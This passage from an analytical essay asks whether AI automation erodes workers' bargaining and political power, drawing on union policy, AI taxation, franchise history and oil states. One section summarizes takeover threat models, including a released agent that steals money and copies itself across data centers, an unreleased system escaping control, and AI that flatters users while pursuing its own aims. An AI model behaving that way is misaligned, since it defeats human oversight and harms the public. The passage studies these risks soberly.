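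The worker in the earlier illustration could lose money because of a false belief. Her employer could buy an AI system for $90,000 a year, so an even split would give her $55,000. If she wrongly believes that the system costs $30,000, she will think that $25,000 is the best she can expect. Her employer has good reason not to correct her, and the AI vendor has a reason to encourage the belief.

Employers may also exaggerate what AI can do to justify cuts they already wanted. Labor Notes, a labor movement publication, quotes the software executive Anil Dash, who says companies have used AI as an excuse for many of the half-million tech layoffs since ChatGPT's release. If he is right, those layoffs are poor evidence that AI can do the work. Labor Notes adds, however, that executives may accept worse work if it costs less. That would make displacement happen sooner, because AI would not have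 to match people before replacing them.

None of these writers measures whether talk of inevitability lowers what workers demand. Arnoud's finding that the threat of automation depresses wages even without adoption is consistent with such an effect, but the employers in his data may really have been able to automate. Some evidence suggests the opposite. The Markup reports that unions use AI to rally workers to organize, and Peterson's best example is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which fear of AI helped keep people on the picket line for five months.

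The objection applies more to a speaker who uses the leverage argument to tell workers that they are about to become powerless than to Drago and Laine, who list union pressure among the things that could slow displacement, or to Kulveit and colleagues, who propose ways to keep people involved. The speaker's forecast may still be correct, even if it discourages workers.

### The leverage workers have now

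In July 2026, Adam Cantwell-Corn, who leads the TUC's policy work on technology and AI, gave two reasons for thinking that workers are currently in a better position than the forecasts suggest.

Companies are struggling to get results from AI. Only one in six UK firms is adopting it, he writes, and outside software engineering few have worked out how to use it systematically. Many employees use AI quietly because they fear that their managers would give them more work. Others use it pointlessly to meet usage targets, which he calls "adoption theatre". Managers need to learn from employees where the tools help and how to reorganize work around them. Ford, for example, recently rehired veteran engineers after its AI systems failed, and an executive admitted that it had paid too little attention to their experience.

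AI is also becoming an electoral issue. Seven in ten people in Britain worry about its economic effects, and 65 percent think that large firms and investors will capture most of the gains. Ministers want companies to adopt AI quickly without a backlash, so Cantwell-Corn argues that unions can ask for something in return. He wants workers to have a legal right to shape high-impact AI at work, and he wants taxes on wealth to rise relative to taxes on work. He notes that Nordic countries, where unions are strong, have some of the highest rates of AI adoption, and suggests that workers there accept new technology because they expect to share in the gains. Those countries are also rich and highly digitized, which may explain their adoption rates instead.

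The leverage he says workers have in the workplace may not last as long as their leverage as voters. Employers need workers' knowledge only while they are learning to use AI, and some of that knowledge may later help to automate the job, but voters keep their votes however good the technology gets. The TUC (2025) acknowledges, in a strategy Cantwell-Corn wrote, that today's AI is "the least capable" it will ever be. He describes the workplace leverage as a window and urges workers to use it now.

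### What bargaining over AI would involve

Suppose a retailer wants software that schedules shifts and flags slow workers for dismissal. If its US workers have a union, the company already has to bargain over the technology's effects, as the World Economic Forum (2024) notes. But most workers have no union and face large obstacles to forming one.

Peterson wants workers to negotiate over whether and how a company uses new technology. In traditional "effects bargaining", they negotiate only after the company has introduced it, over severance pay and perhaps some retraining for the people the company no longer needs.

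To do that, workers need to know what their employer plans. Commonplace proposes that companies with 500 or more employees, which employ over half the US workforce, give notice before they deploy AI that affects pay, hours or conditions. The retailer would have to disclose the software's purpose and expected impact, discuss it in good faith and issue a written decision before switching it on. This would give workers less power than a union that can strike, because the retailer would only have to consult them and could still go ahead over their objections.

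Workers could then negotiate over the design. The retailer's staff might welcome the scheduling tool if it let them swap shifts, and refuse the part that tracks their speed. Cantwell-Corn similarly describes British logistics workers who like AI for health and safety but don't want employers to use in-cab cameras mainly to watch and punish drivers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that unions and minimum legal standards encourage companies to choose AI that complements workers' skills rather than replacing them.

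The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* calls for Congress to ban firing and discipline by AI without human involvement. Workers would also get adequate warning and a chance to correct faulty data. Those rights matter because a supervisor who approves every recommendation without reviewing it is still technically involved. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required notice before employers used AI for such decisions and allowed workers to appeal, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, calling it "overly broad".

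Finally, workers who dislike the result should be able to afford to quit. The Economic Policy Institute wants better unemployment insurance, cheaper health care and sustained low unemployment. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes a levy that would give each worker a fund to spend on union membership, training or legal help, partly to reach workers with little influence in their workplace.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, from November 2026, puts unions at the center of this program. It says unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement, and it recommends that policymakers pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union. The brief is the second in a series on AI policy, after one on unemployment insurance. Both recommend policies the institute would want even if AI did not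 exist, which is consistent with what Bivens and Zipperer argued in 2024.

A retailer that agrees to protect jobs may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers set terms for a whole industry, would bind both. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* recommends it on the grounds that high union membership is sometimes not enough during a technological transition. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* considers it together with industry boards that set standards.

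### When employers no longer need the work

Someone who accepts the leverage argument can agree with most of this and still doubt that it will last. Bargaining rights help workers most when an employer would lose a lot from a strike. If AI can do the work, workers may still have those rights but win little with them.

The earlier example can show both effects. The worker produces $120,000 a year and could get $20,000 elsewhere. Without a union, her wage is halfway between $20,000 and the most her employer will pay. Suppose a strong union would raise it to three-quarters of the way.

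| Yearly cost of the AI system | Pay without a union | Pay with a strong union | What the union adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None available | $70,000 | $95,000 | $25,000 |
| $90,000 | $55,000 | $72,500 | $17,500 |
| $30,000 | $25,000 | $27,500 | $2,500 |

The top row shows the history that Mishel and Bivens describe, in which workers lose their union and $25,000 a year with no machine involved. Each column, read downward, shows the leverage argument. With a $90,000 system available, a union is still well worth having, and a union worker earns more than a nonunion worker did before AI. With a $30,000 system, the union can do little about pay. The two accounts are compatible in this example because laws and unions determine how workers and employers divide the gains, while technology determines how much there is to divide. The union worker also loses more than the nonunion worker when the first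 system arrives, $22,500 against $15,000, which fits Arnoud's finding that the threat of automation has a larger effect where unions are stronger.

The labor researchers Bivens and Zipperer would dispute that the last row will ever describe most of the economy. They cite David Autor and Anna Salomons's finding that when productivity in one sector rises by 1 percent, employment there falls by about 0.1 percent but grows by more than that elsewhere, because people spend the extra income and other businesses get cheaper supplies. Bivens and Zipperer add that even very optimistic forecasts in 2024 had AI raising annual productivity growth only to about 2.5 percent, a rate the US economy sustained for decades after the Second World War with lower unemployment than in recent decades. This is reassuring if AI resembles earlier technologies, but new spending creates jobs only if employers need people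 to do the new work, and the leverage argument assumes that eventually they won't.

Another answer is that bargaining can influence the technology itself. If unions push companies toward tools that make workers more productive, fewer employers will have a cheap substitute for them. That seems plausible for a hospital or a car factory with a large workforce. Bargaining does less at a new company that relies on AI from the start, because it has no workforce to bargain. The Roosevelt Institute wants unions to organize where exposure to AI is highest and membership is lowest, but those may also be the places where the threat of a strike is weakening fastest.

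Some workers, including those who build AI, may keep their leverage for longer. In spring 2026, the TUC newsletter *Workers and Machines* reported that staff at Google DeepMind in London had voted to unionize and asked management to recognize their unions. Some told the Guardian that they did not want their work to support authoritarianism. But they are a small group, and their employer is also trying to automate much of what they do.

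One can also expect mass displacement and still support the labor program. Ramamurti, in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, predicts that AI will probably replace millions of American jobs over the next decade. He favors giving workers more power over how employers deploy it, and cites the Hollywood writers as evidence that this can work. He sees bargaining as a way to shape the transition, which doesn't require workers to be indispensable forever.

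The best answer is probably to turn the leverage workers have today into law. A union contract comes up for renewal every few years, and by then the employer may no longer need many of the workers it covers. A statute that requires a human decision on firing, or puts workers on company boards, stays in force until a legislature repeals it, even if workers can no longer strike effectively. But someone has to enforce it, and employers who no longer need workers will have money to spend on getting it weakened. The labor remedy would then depend on people keeping their political power after losing their economic leverage, which they can't do if the leverage argument is right.

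## The view that job loss and loss of control are separate problems

Some people think that voters can keep their power after employers stop needing them. If that is true, the leverage argument fails at its third step, the claim that political influence falls along with bargaining power. Other critics accept that most people could lose influence this way but doubt that everyone would. Others point out that the worst AI disasters could happen in an economy with full employment.

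### Taxing AI and keeping the vote

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. The proposal is mainly meant to help courts work out which of millions of AI agents caused a harm and who is legally responsible for it. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and be sued. AI systems would run it, identifiable people would own it, and a digital certificate would tie each action to the company.

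One worry is that such companies would get rich and leave people with a shrinking share of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and at present there is a good chance that they will go to the few companies that develop the technology. A registered company at least has assets that a government can find, tax and hand out, either to people who have lost their jobs or to everyone. Taxes on wages can make people work less, but AI systems may have no preference for leisure, so taxing their earnings might do less damage.

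Suppose a country wants to pay $30,000 a year to each of 50 million people who have lost their jobs. That costs $1.5 trillion, so at a tax rate of 50 percent the A-corps would need $3 trillion in taxable profit. If they spent a third of that profit on new chips and deducted the cost, the same tax would pay for only $20,000 each. An AI company can describe almost any purchase of computing power as a business expense, so the money available for payments would depend heavily on what the tax authority lets it deduct. The design of the payment matters too. The US earned income tax credit, one of the models that Arbel and colleagues mention, tops up wages, so it gives nothing to someone who has none.

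People who hold this view rely on politics to address other kinds of disempowerment. Voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it builds a record of trustworthy behavior. They could also require developers to vary how they train AI, so that the systems don't all have the same goals.

This part of the reply is weak because it assumes that votes will still count, which the leverage argument puts in doubt. For votes to count, elections would have to stay fair, and officials and security forces would have to carry out the results even when the companies paying most of the taxes dislike them. The evidence on whether governments respect the votes of people whose work they don't need comes from oil states and the history of voting rights.

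People would also have to remain the only voters. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) advises against giving AI systems votes or property for the foreseeable future. A company can copy an AI system in seconds, while a person takes decades to raise, so AI voters could soon outnumber human ones. The A-corp is a difficult case for this advice because people legally own it, but the AI systems that run it decide how to use its property.

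### A strike without work

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that sharing wealth may not last, since a government that pays people an income can later stop. They suggest sharing power as well, by having the state give each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate the portion or lease it to someone else, so an AI company would have to pay them to use it. Citizens could also refuse to let it be used, much as workers can refuse to work.

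In a country of 100 million people whose keys control 40 percent of its computing power, one person's refusal would have almost no effect, but if a quarter of them refused together, a tenth of the country's computing power would go idle. That would hurt, and it would also give people who cannot strike a reason to organize.

The key requirement would need to cover new chips as they are added. If the country's computing power doubled three times and none of the new chips required a key, citizens would control 5 percent of the total, and the same boycott would idle only 1.25 percent. AI companies would have strong reason to build their new data centers outside the scheme or outside the country.

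Citizens would also need to be able to afford a boycott. Someone who lives on the lease payments would lose their income by withholding the key, as a striking worker loses wages. Those who kept leasing would earn more, because computing power would be scarcer. Unions handle these problems with strike funds and picket lines, and key holders would probably need something similar.

The most serious weakness is that the state issues the keys. A government can jail strikers but can't easily get skilled work out of people who refuse, whereas it could cancel a key with a software update or order the chip maker to ignore it. The scheme would need chips that the government cannot override, or courts and officials willing to stop it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues give the idea only a few sentences and leave these questions open, but they address the one-sided dependence on government that Kulveit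 and colleagues see in redistribution.

### Living on capital

People might keep power by owning capital instead of by working. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, argues this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people will stop earning wages. But if AI does all the work and owns nothing, all income goes to human owners of capital. If workers now receive $60 of every $100 of income and owners receive $40, owners would then receive the full $100.

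Davidson thinks AI systems might save little even if they earned wages. Developers could keep making copies, and the copies would compete for work until their pay barely covered the cost of running them. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50 percent. However, some companies earn more than they spend and build a lasting lead despite competition, and successful AI systems might do the same.

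This argument offers little comfort to most people, because they own little capital. Davidson acknowledges this; he expects wealth to become highly concentrated among humans and argues only that humanity as a whole would not lose it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that owners would depend heavily on the state to protect their property. Davidson answers that they already do. That is true, but losing that protection would be worse for people who live entirely on investments because, unlike workers who lose their savings, they could not earn more.

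Ownership would protect most people only if they bought capital while they still earned wages, or received it from the state. They would also need to avoid selling it in a bad year and to own part of whatever is growing fastest. Ordinary investors often cannot buy into a new company until much of its growth has already happened.

### Disasters that need no layoffs

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways people could lose control of AI. In the first, companies and armies come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody can switch it off without serious harm. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it does involve displaced workers. In the second, one person deliberately releases a capable agent without safeguards. The agent steals money online, copies itself across data centers, and may go on to attack people with biological weapons.

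The third is an accident at a developer or a government project. Suppose an AI system does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and its developer runs 10,000 copies. Even if the overall speedup is only tenfold, the developer makes a decade of progress in a year, perhaps too fast for anyone to check that each new system is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues think a developer who attempted this at full speed today would very probably lose control. The loss of control could happen before the developer sold the system to anyone, and until then only its own researchers' jobs would be at stake.

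The reverse is possible as well. AI systems could take over every job and still do exactly what their owners tell them.

| | Most people keep their jobs | AI replaces most workers |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep control of AI** | Hospitals use AI to read scans. Doctors check the results and can stop using it. | AI runs the factories and offices. Its owners can change its instructions or switch it off. |
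| **People lose control of AI** | A developer's unreleased system copies itself to outside computers, and nobody can shut it down. | Companies and armies rely on AI that they no longer understand and cannot switch off without collapse. |

Either problem can occur without the other. People keep control despite mass job loss in the example of the obedient factories, and they lose it without mass job loss in the example of the escaped system. The argument only requires both cases to be possible, however unlikely.

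Job loss and loss of control can be related even if each can happen without the other. In a hypothetical set of 100 futures, AI replaces most workers in 60, and people lose control in 18 of those 60. Most people keep their jobs in the other 40, and people lose control in 4 of them. Loss of control is therefore three times as likely in the futures where AI has replaced most workers, at 30 percent compared with 10 percent.

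Those figures would not show whether job loss contributes to loss of control, because very capable AI might cause both. In that case, a law that saved jobs would do little to keep AI under control. The leverage argument requires job loss itself to add to the danger, which it could do in at least two ways. Switching AI off becomes more disruptive as people lose the skills to do the work themselves. People may also lose some protection from AI that doesn't share their aims once it no longer needs their work. A system that relies on human miners and power engineers has a reason to keep them alive, just as even very bad governments have mostly needed living subjects.

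Hendrycks and colleagues propose different remedies for each route to loss of control. They would keep powerful systems and chips away from terrorists and hostile states to stop people from releasing dangerous agents. They expect rival governments to deter reckless research projects by threatening sabotage. For gradual dependence, they suggest better AI forecasts for decision-makers and a legal duty for AI agents to act loyally toward the people they serve. A union contract could not contain an unreleased system, although staff at the company might refuse to build it.

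### Why would owners lose control of AI that obeys them?

Many objections to Kulveit and colleagues come from researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. These researchers mostly accept that ordinary people could lose influence once nobody needs their work, but they doubt that the most powerful people would lose it too.

Davidson asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if AI were aligned. Only a few dozen people control the leading countries and developers. If alignment works, they will have extremely capable, honest assistants that would warn them if they were about to lose power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He based this guess on a couple of days' work on the paper,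 so the exact figure deserves little weight.

His case relies heavily on the ability of these few people to coordinate. Suppose two rival companies each make $10 billion a year while their owners stay in charge. If one hands every decision to AI, it makes $15 billion and the other makes $4 billion. If both do, they make $6 billion each. In any single year, a company makes more by handing over, whatever its rival does. But if they compete year after year, and each responds to the other's handover with its own, the first to hand over makes an extra $5 billion in the first year and $4 billion less than before in every later year, so owners who care about the future would hold back.

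That changes if the first year's lead is enough to ruin the rival, because the company that moved first then keeps its $15 billion and nobody is left to retaliate. Davidson thinks coordination should be fairly easy because there are few big players, governments can regulate companies, and AI could help the parties reach a deal. People who expect an early lead in AI to be decisive have less reason to agree with him.

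The paper disputes the idea that a few dozen people control a state or a large company. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. It gives the example of the British monarch, in whose name the government still collects taxes without consulting him on how to spend them. AI working for a government might likewise serve the institution, with officials approving decisions they no longer make. If it served the president personally, a republic would have become a personal dictatorship, which citizens and much of the state would fight.

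The British monarchy is a weaker example of gradual disempowerment than it looks. Charles I was executed after a war with Parliament, and a later revolution drove out James II. British kings gave up much of their power because others used force or credibly threatened it, which looks more like an abrupt takeover than a gradual one. Davidson also asks why officials would not notice that the AI had stopped serving them and change its instructions. If the AI followed the state's stated purposes, it would have to protect the public, since that is one of them.

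Another reply is that leaders may see the danger and accept it. One of the authors imagines someone who takes a deal to be rich and powerful for a century and then lose all control to their AI. Anyone who refuses may fall behind those who accept. The same author expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so companies might know how to build systems that serve people and still sell unsafe ones. Davidson would count the unsafe systems as misaligned, because an AI that represented its owner's interests would not take control after 100 years.

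Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what humanity would want after careful reflection, the authors agree that a gradual loss of power requires either misaligned AI or a concentration of power among people. If it means only that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, they think everyone could lose control without either. Under this second definition, Davidson would worry much less about a gradual loss than about AI that seeks power.

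They disagree more about culture. Davidson thinks that people with most of the money will decide what AI produces for them. He expects those who fall for addictive or manipulative content to do visibly badly, and others to copy the people who are flourishing. The authors reply that culture shapes what people want in the first place. Even now, they say, anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can influence what a billionaire believes. The owners of the AI that makes the content may still be in charge, as Davidson says, but a company competing for attention will produce whatever holds it.

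Davidson tries to make the best case for the paper and finds it more convincing than he expected. He pictures about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their systems for sale. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and they come to believe it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own aims. A sensible minority invests carefully and keeps some control, but its share shrinks. Many people could keep their jobs for much of this scenario, because the damage comes from competition and changing beliefs.

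He also sees less need to act early. A coup or an AI takeover may be too far along to stop by the time people notice it, but a slow process gives them time to understand what is happening and respond, with help from AI. 80,000 Hours lists a similar objection, that advanced AI would solve the problem by default if people avoided the other risks. AI that was only slightly misaligned could also help researchers fix it, and each improvement would make the next one easier. But the extra time helps only if people can still change course, and in the kind of dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, switching AI off gets harder with every year of delay.

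Not everyone would count a handover of control to AI as a loss. Davidson writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that it could be "a grave mistake" to keep control from well-aligned AI that would govern better. 80,000 Hours allows that a society run by benevolent AI could look like a utopia, but it worries that people would hand over control unintentionally and in a way that few of them would endorse.

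If Davidson is right, the leverage argument is more accurate as a warning about which people will rule than about the end of human rule. Most workers would lose their influence in either case.

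## Does political power depend on being needed as workers?

Arbel and colleagues' plan for voters to tax AI companies works only if governments keep answering to people whose work nobody needs. According to the third step of the leverage argument, they won't. The relevant history includes how ordinary people first got the vote and how citizens have fared in countries where the government depends on oil revenue.

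### Why the rich gave poorer people the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich in nineteenth-century Western countries extended the vote to poorer people because they feared a revolution and had no cheaper way to prevent it. The rich controlled most Western governments at the time and could expect poorer voters to tax them. Britain nonetheless extended the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927.

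It would have been cheaper for the rich to keep power and hand out money than to give people the vote. But the poor can threaten a revolt only at certain moments, such as during a slump or after a lost war. Once the moment passes, the rich have no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this in advance. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes this as a commitment problem in its background paper for that year's economics prize, which Acemoglu and Robinson shared. Giving people the vote solves the problem because they can then set taxes themselves, even when there is no threat of revolt.

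In the model, the poor are a majority and can always seize the country's capital by revolting. A revolt would destroy all of that capital in a quiet period, so nobody tries one then, but only part of it in a crisis. The rich see which kind of period it is, then decide whether to extend the vote and, if they don't, how much to share. The poor then decide whether to revolt. Taxes have a ceiling because, above a certain rate, people move their capital to uses the government can't tax.

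Suppose a country has 100 people. Eighty earn $10,000 a year and the other 20 earn $110,000, for a total of $3 million. The highest workable tax rate is 40 percent, and the revenue is shared equally. A revolt during a crisis would leave the poorer 80 in control of an economy 40 percent of its former size.

| What the rich do | Average yearly income of a poor person |
|---|---|
| Share nothing, and nobody revolts | $10,000 |
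| Share the tax only in crises, which come one year in ten | $10,800 |
| Lose everything in a revolt | $15,000 |
| Share the tax only in crises, which come three years in four | $16,000 |
| Give the poor the vote, so that they share the tax every year | $18,000 |

If crises are rare, occasional payments are worth less to the poor than a revolt. The rich would keep $78,000 each under majority rule and nothing after a revolution, so they extend the vote. If crises are common, the payments come so often that the poor have no reason to revolt, and the rich stay in charge.

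A well-organized population may therefore win material benefits instead of political power. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labor movement. Germany introduced a welfare state in the nineteenth century but remained under the control of a Prussian oligarchy until its defeat in the First World War. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in its 1949 reform and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, when both governments feared communism, but neither became a democracy until much later.

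The British record fits the idea that fear drove reform. Riots preceded the 1832 Reform Act, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". More unrest, including riots in Hyde Park, preceded the 1867 act, which made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen, 2022) finds a similar pattern after the Russian Revolution of 1917, when elites elsewhere gave urban workers shorter hours and larger social transfers.

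Acemoglu and Robinson accept that fear of revolution wasn't the only reason elites extended the vote. They say changing values, competition between elite parties and pressure from the middle class probably contributed too, especially to votes for women, and they call the American evidence mixed. Anyone using the original paper's algebra will also need their correction, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018).

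### A population that can revolt but can't strike

Strikes play no part in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Income comes from capital, which they define to include skills as well as land and machines, and the rich make concessions because the poor might take that capital.

Now suppose AI does the work of all 80 poor people, and the whole $3 million goes to the 20 owners. The poor would lose all their economic leverage, because a strike would cost the owners nothing, but they would have more reason to revolt than before. A revolt would still bring each of them $15,000 a year, and they would no longer give up $10,000 in wages to get it. The 40 percent tax would bring them only $12,000 each, so even after granting the vote, the owners would face a revolt unless they found a way to share more than that.

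This is the best historical argument against the third step, but it assumes that revolts succeed. Rebels may be unable to enter a data center guarded by machines, and those who do get in gain little if its owners can disable the chips from another country.

Norad's *Pillars of Protest*, a report from Norway's aid agency, attributes the success of mass protest to the size of the movement and the chance that people inside the regime change sides. People without jobs can still protest in large numbers, but a movement also needs defectors from the regime. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI police and soldiers because they might never refuse an order. On this account of democracy, automating the army would do more political damage than automating offices.

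Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that people who have the vote cannot lose it, whereas the leverage argument is largely about people losing political power they already hold. They know this is a simplification, and in a later paper, *Theory of Political Transitions*, they note that Latin America has had many military coups aimed at reducing redistribution. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848 and took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, even though French employers needed those men's work just as much as they had two years before. A coup followed in 1851.

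Protest doesn't always push a government toward democracy either. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world, summarizes work by Djuve and Knutsen on regime changes that a country's own leaders carry out. The chance of such a change in a given year rises from under 2 percent to between 3 and 5 percent if there was mass mobilization the year before. Some of these changes create democracies, while others make the country more autocratic.

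### Which protesters have won democracy

The sociologist Adaner Usmani thinks that Acemoglu and Robinson focus on the wrong threat. In his view, ordinary people win democracy when they can disrupt the work the rich depend on, and unexpected rebellion matters less. He explains this in *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019), a post on the Marxist Sociology Blog that summarizes his 2018 article of the same name in the *American Journal of Sociology*.

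The state needs tax revenue, so it takes notice of anyone who can disrupt the economy. A rich investor can do that alone by withholding investment. Workers have to act together, which is harder, and some are much better placed to do so than others. Miners and railway workers, for example, work side by side in large groups, and their strikes bring a great deal of other work to a halt.

Usmani therefore measured the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, across dozens of countries and much of the modern period. Other things equal, countries became more democratic as that share grew. Powerful landlords had the opposite effect. These were the two most consistent predictors, though he also found some evidence that education, inequality and democratic neighbors help.

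If Usmani is right, democracy came from workers' ability to strike, which automation threatens. But his measure of that ability is indirect. Countries with many factory workers also tend to have cities, newspapers and political parties, so it is difficult to separate the effect of being able to strike from the effects of everything else that comes with industry.

Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, collected data on movements opposing governments around the world from 1900 to 2006 and recorded which social group dominated each one. They then tested whether democracy was more likely to follow some types of movement than others, or than periods without organized mass opposition. It was most likely to follow movements led by industrial workers, and that result held up against the alternative explanations they tested. The evidence for the urban middle classes was mixed. An earlier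 version, *Who Revolt?*, used data up to 2012 and also tried to account for the possibility that movements arise where democracy is already more likely. The result for workers was again more robust than the result for the middle classes.

*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives organization at least as much weight as strikes in explaining how workers can challenge a dictatorship. It points to unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties, which workers can use to coordinate. During the Arab Spring, Tunisia's pro-democracy coalition included organized labor, while the coalition in Egypt, which is now an autocracy again, consisted mainly of middle-class professionals.

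The same study found that peasant movements rarely led to democracy. This is a problem for the leverage argument, because peasants grow the food everyone else eats, and a society needs that work as much as any other. Dahlum and colleagues suggest that these movements may have lacked the power to change the regime or the motivation to make it democratic.

Other groups have mattered too. In *Intellectuals and Democratization*, Kurzman and Leahey (2011) found that countries' democracy scores rose more between 1989 and 1996 where a larger share of adults had higher education. Their measures of the working class and the middle class also had significant effects. Education could survive the loss of jobs, at least for a generation, though Drago and Laine doubt that a government would keep paying for it.

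These studies are about gaining democracy, and keeping it may take less worker power. US private-sector unions have shrunk dramatically since the 1950s, and Americans still choose their governments. Usmani would probably answer that the decline of unions has reduced Americans' influence, since he thinks defending democracy requires rebuilding ordinary people's ability to challenge the rich. American workers also still have jobs, so they can stop work even without a union.

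### What oil does to democracy

Oil states come closer to the situation the leverage argument describes, because a small workforce can produce most of the government's income. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) was the first careful statistical test of whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. It used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 (most democratic), and measured oil wealth as the value of fuel exports relative to GDP. It controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the year, and the country's democracy score five years earlier.

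In Ross's figures, each extra percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. Kuwait's fuel exports were 46 percent of GDP, which implies a score about 1.6 points lower than that of a similar country without oil. Norway's were 13 percent, which implies a score about half a point lower. OECD membership was associated with a score 1.5 points higher, so even on these figures Norway's democracy is not very surprising. Exports of other minerals had roughly the same effect as oil.

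Ross considers three explanations. Under the "rentier effect", a government with oil money can tax people lightly, spend generously and prevent independent groups from forming, so fewer people demand a say. Under the "repression effect", the money pays for soldiers and secret police. The last, the "modernization effect", is closest to the leverage argument. Describing the work of the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, Ross writes that ordinary economic growth gives people education and specialized skills "that enhance their bargaining power against elites". Growth based on oil may not give people these skills or this education.

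If AI weakens ordinary people's influence through the rentier effect, continuing to tax them might help preserve it, but limits on surveillance and automated weapons would help more if the cause is repression. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, which is a reason to doubt at least the tax part of the rentier effect.

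Ross also reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. This weakens his result, because oil states might be less democratic for some lasting reason that has little to do with oil, such as how they were founded.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built on that objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over much longer periods, often from before they had significant oil income, and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as that income grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record mixes two eras. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalized the industry and took the money themselves, and from about 1980 oil did hinder democracy.

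Smith and Waldner also suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the political curse may exist only in certain periods or places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from a government that controls a large income that doesn't come from its citizens. AI profits would create that danger in a country that taxes them heavily or owns the companies. If a country's AI came from foreign firms that paid it little tax, its government would instead be short of money and would still depend on whatever its people could earn.

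### Comfort without power

Norway, Alaska and the Gulf monarchies have all prospered from oil, but their politics are very different. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and most Norwegians work and pay tax. Alaska has no state income tax and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. At the next election, Alaskans chose a governor who had promised larger payments. But Alaska doesn't control the US constitution, the federal courts or the army, so oil revenue alone could never have made its governor an absolute ruler.

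The Gulf monarchies had no such democratic institutions before the oil money arrived. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants they had once relied on. According to another study he cites, oil paid for spending programs in Saudi Arabia that reduced the pressure for democracy.

Some writers on AI assume that Gulf citizens must therefore be poor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a surcharge on AI use, claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty" and that such states have no incentive to look after their people.

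The claim that people in oil-rich states are poor is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ross treats the lack of democracy in the Arab oil states as puzzling because they are rich. High average income can hide a lot of poverty, but Saudi and Omani citizens generally get free schooling and health care, and many have government jobs. The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela, where the economy collapsed in the 2010s. But Venezuela also had plenty of oil before the collapse, so oil can't fully explain the poverty there.

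The error affects the argument, because Gulf citizens are a counterexample to the simplest version of its fourth step. Their rulers depend little on taxing them but have spent heavily on them anyway. Most of these citizens, however, cannot replace their rulers. Even in Kuwait, which has had the region's strongest elected parliament, the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years, though Kuwaitis remained among the richest people in the world.

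The Gulf states show that people can live comfortably without political power, for decades at least. This offers some reassurance to people who fear that AI will bring mass poverty, but not to those who care mainly about self-government. The Gulf also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Germany, in which rulers who fear unrest pay people well and keep control. If that account is right, people's comfort depends on their rulers' fear. Gulf rulers need soldiers who will obey them and a public that stays calm. A government with AI soldiers would have less to fear, and its generosity might depend on habit, religion or family feeling.

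### Workers whose labor others needed but who had no vote

The Gulf also shows that workers can be needed and still have little political power. Foreigners make up most of the workforce in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. These economies would stop without them, yet they can't vote, and a worker who causes trouble may have to leave the country.

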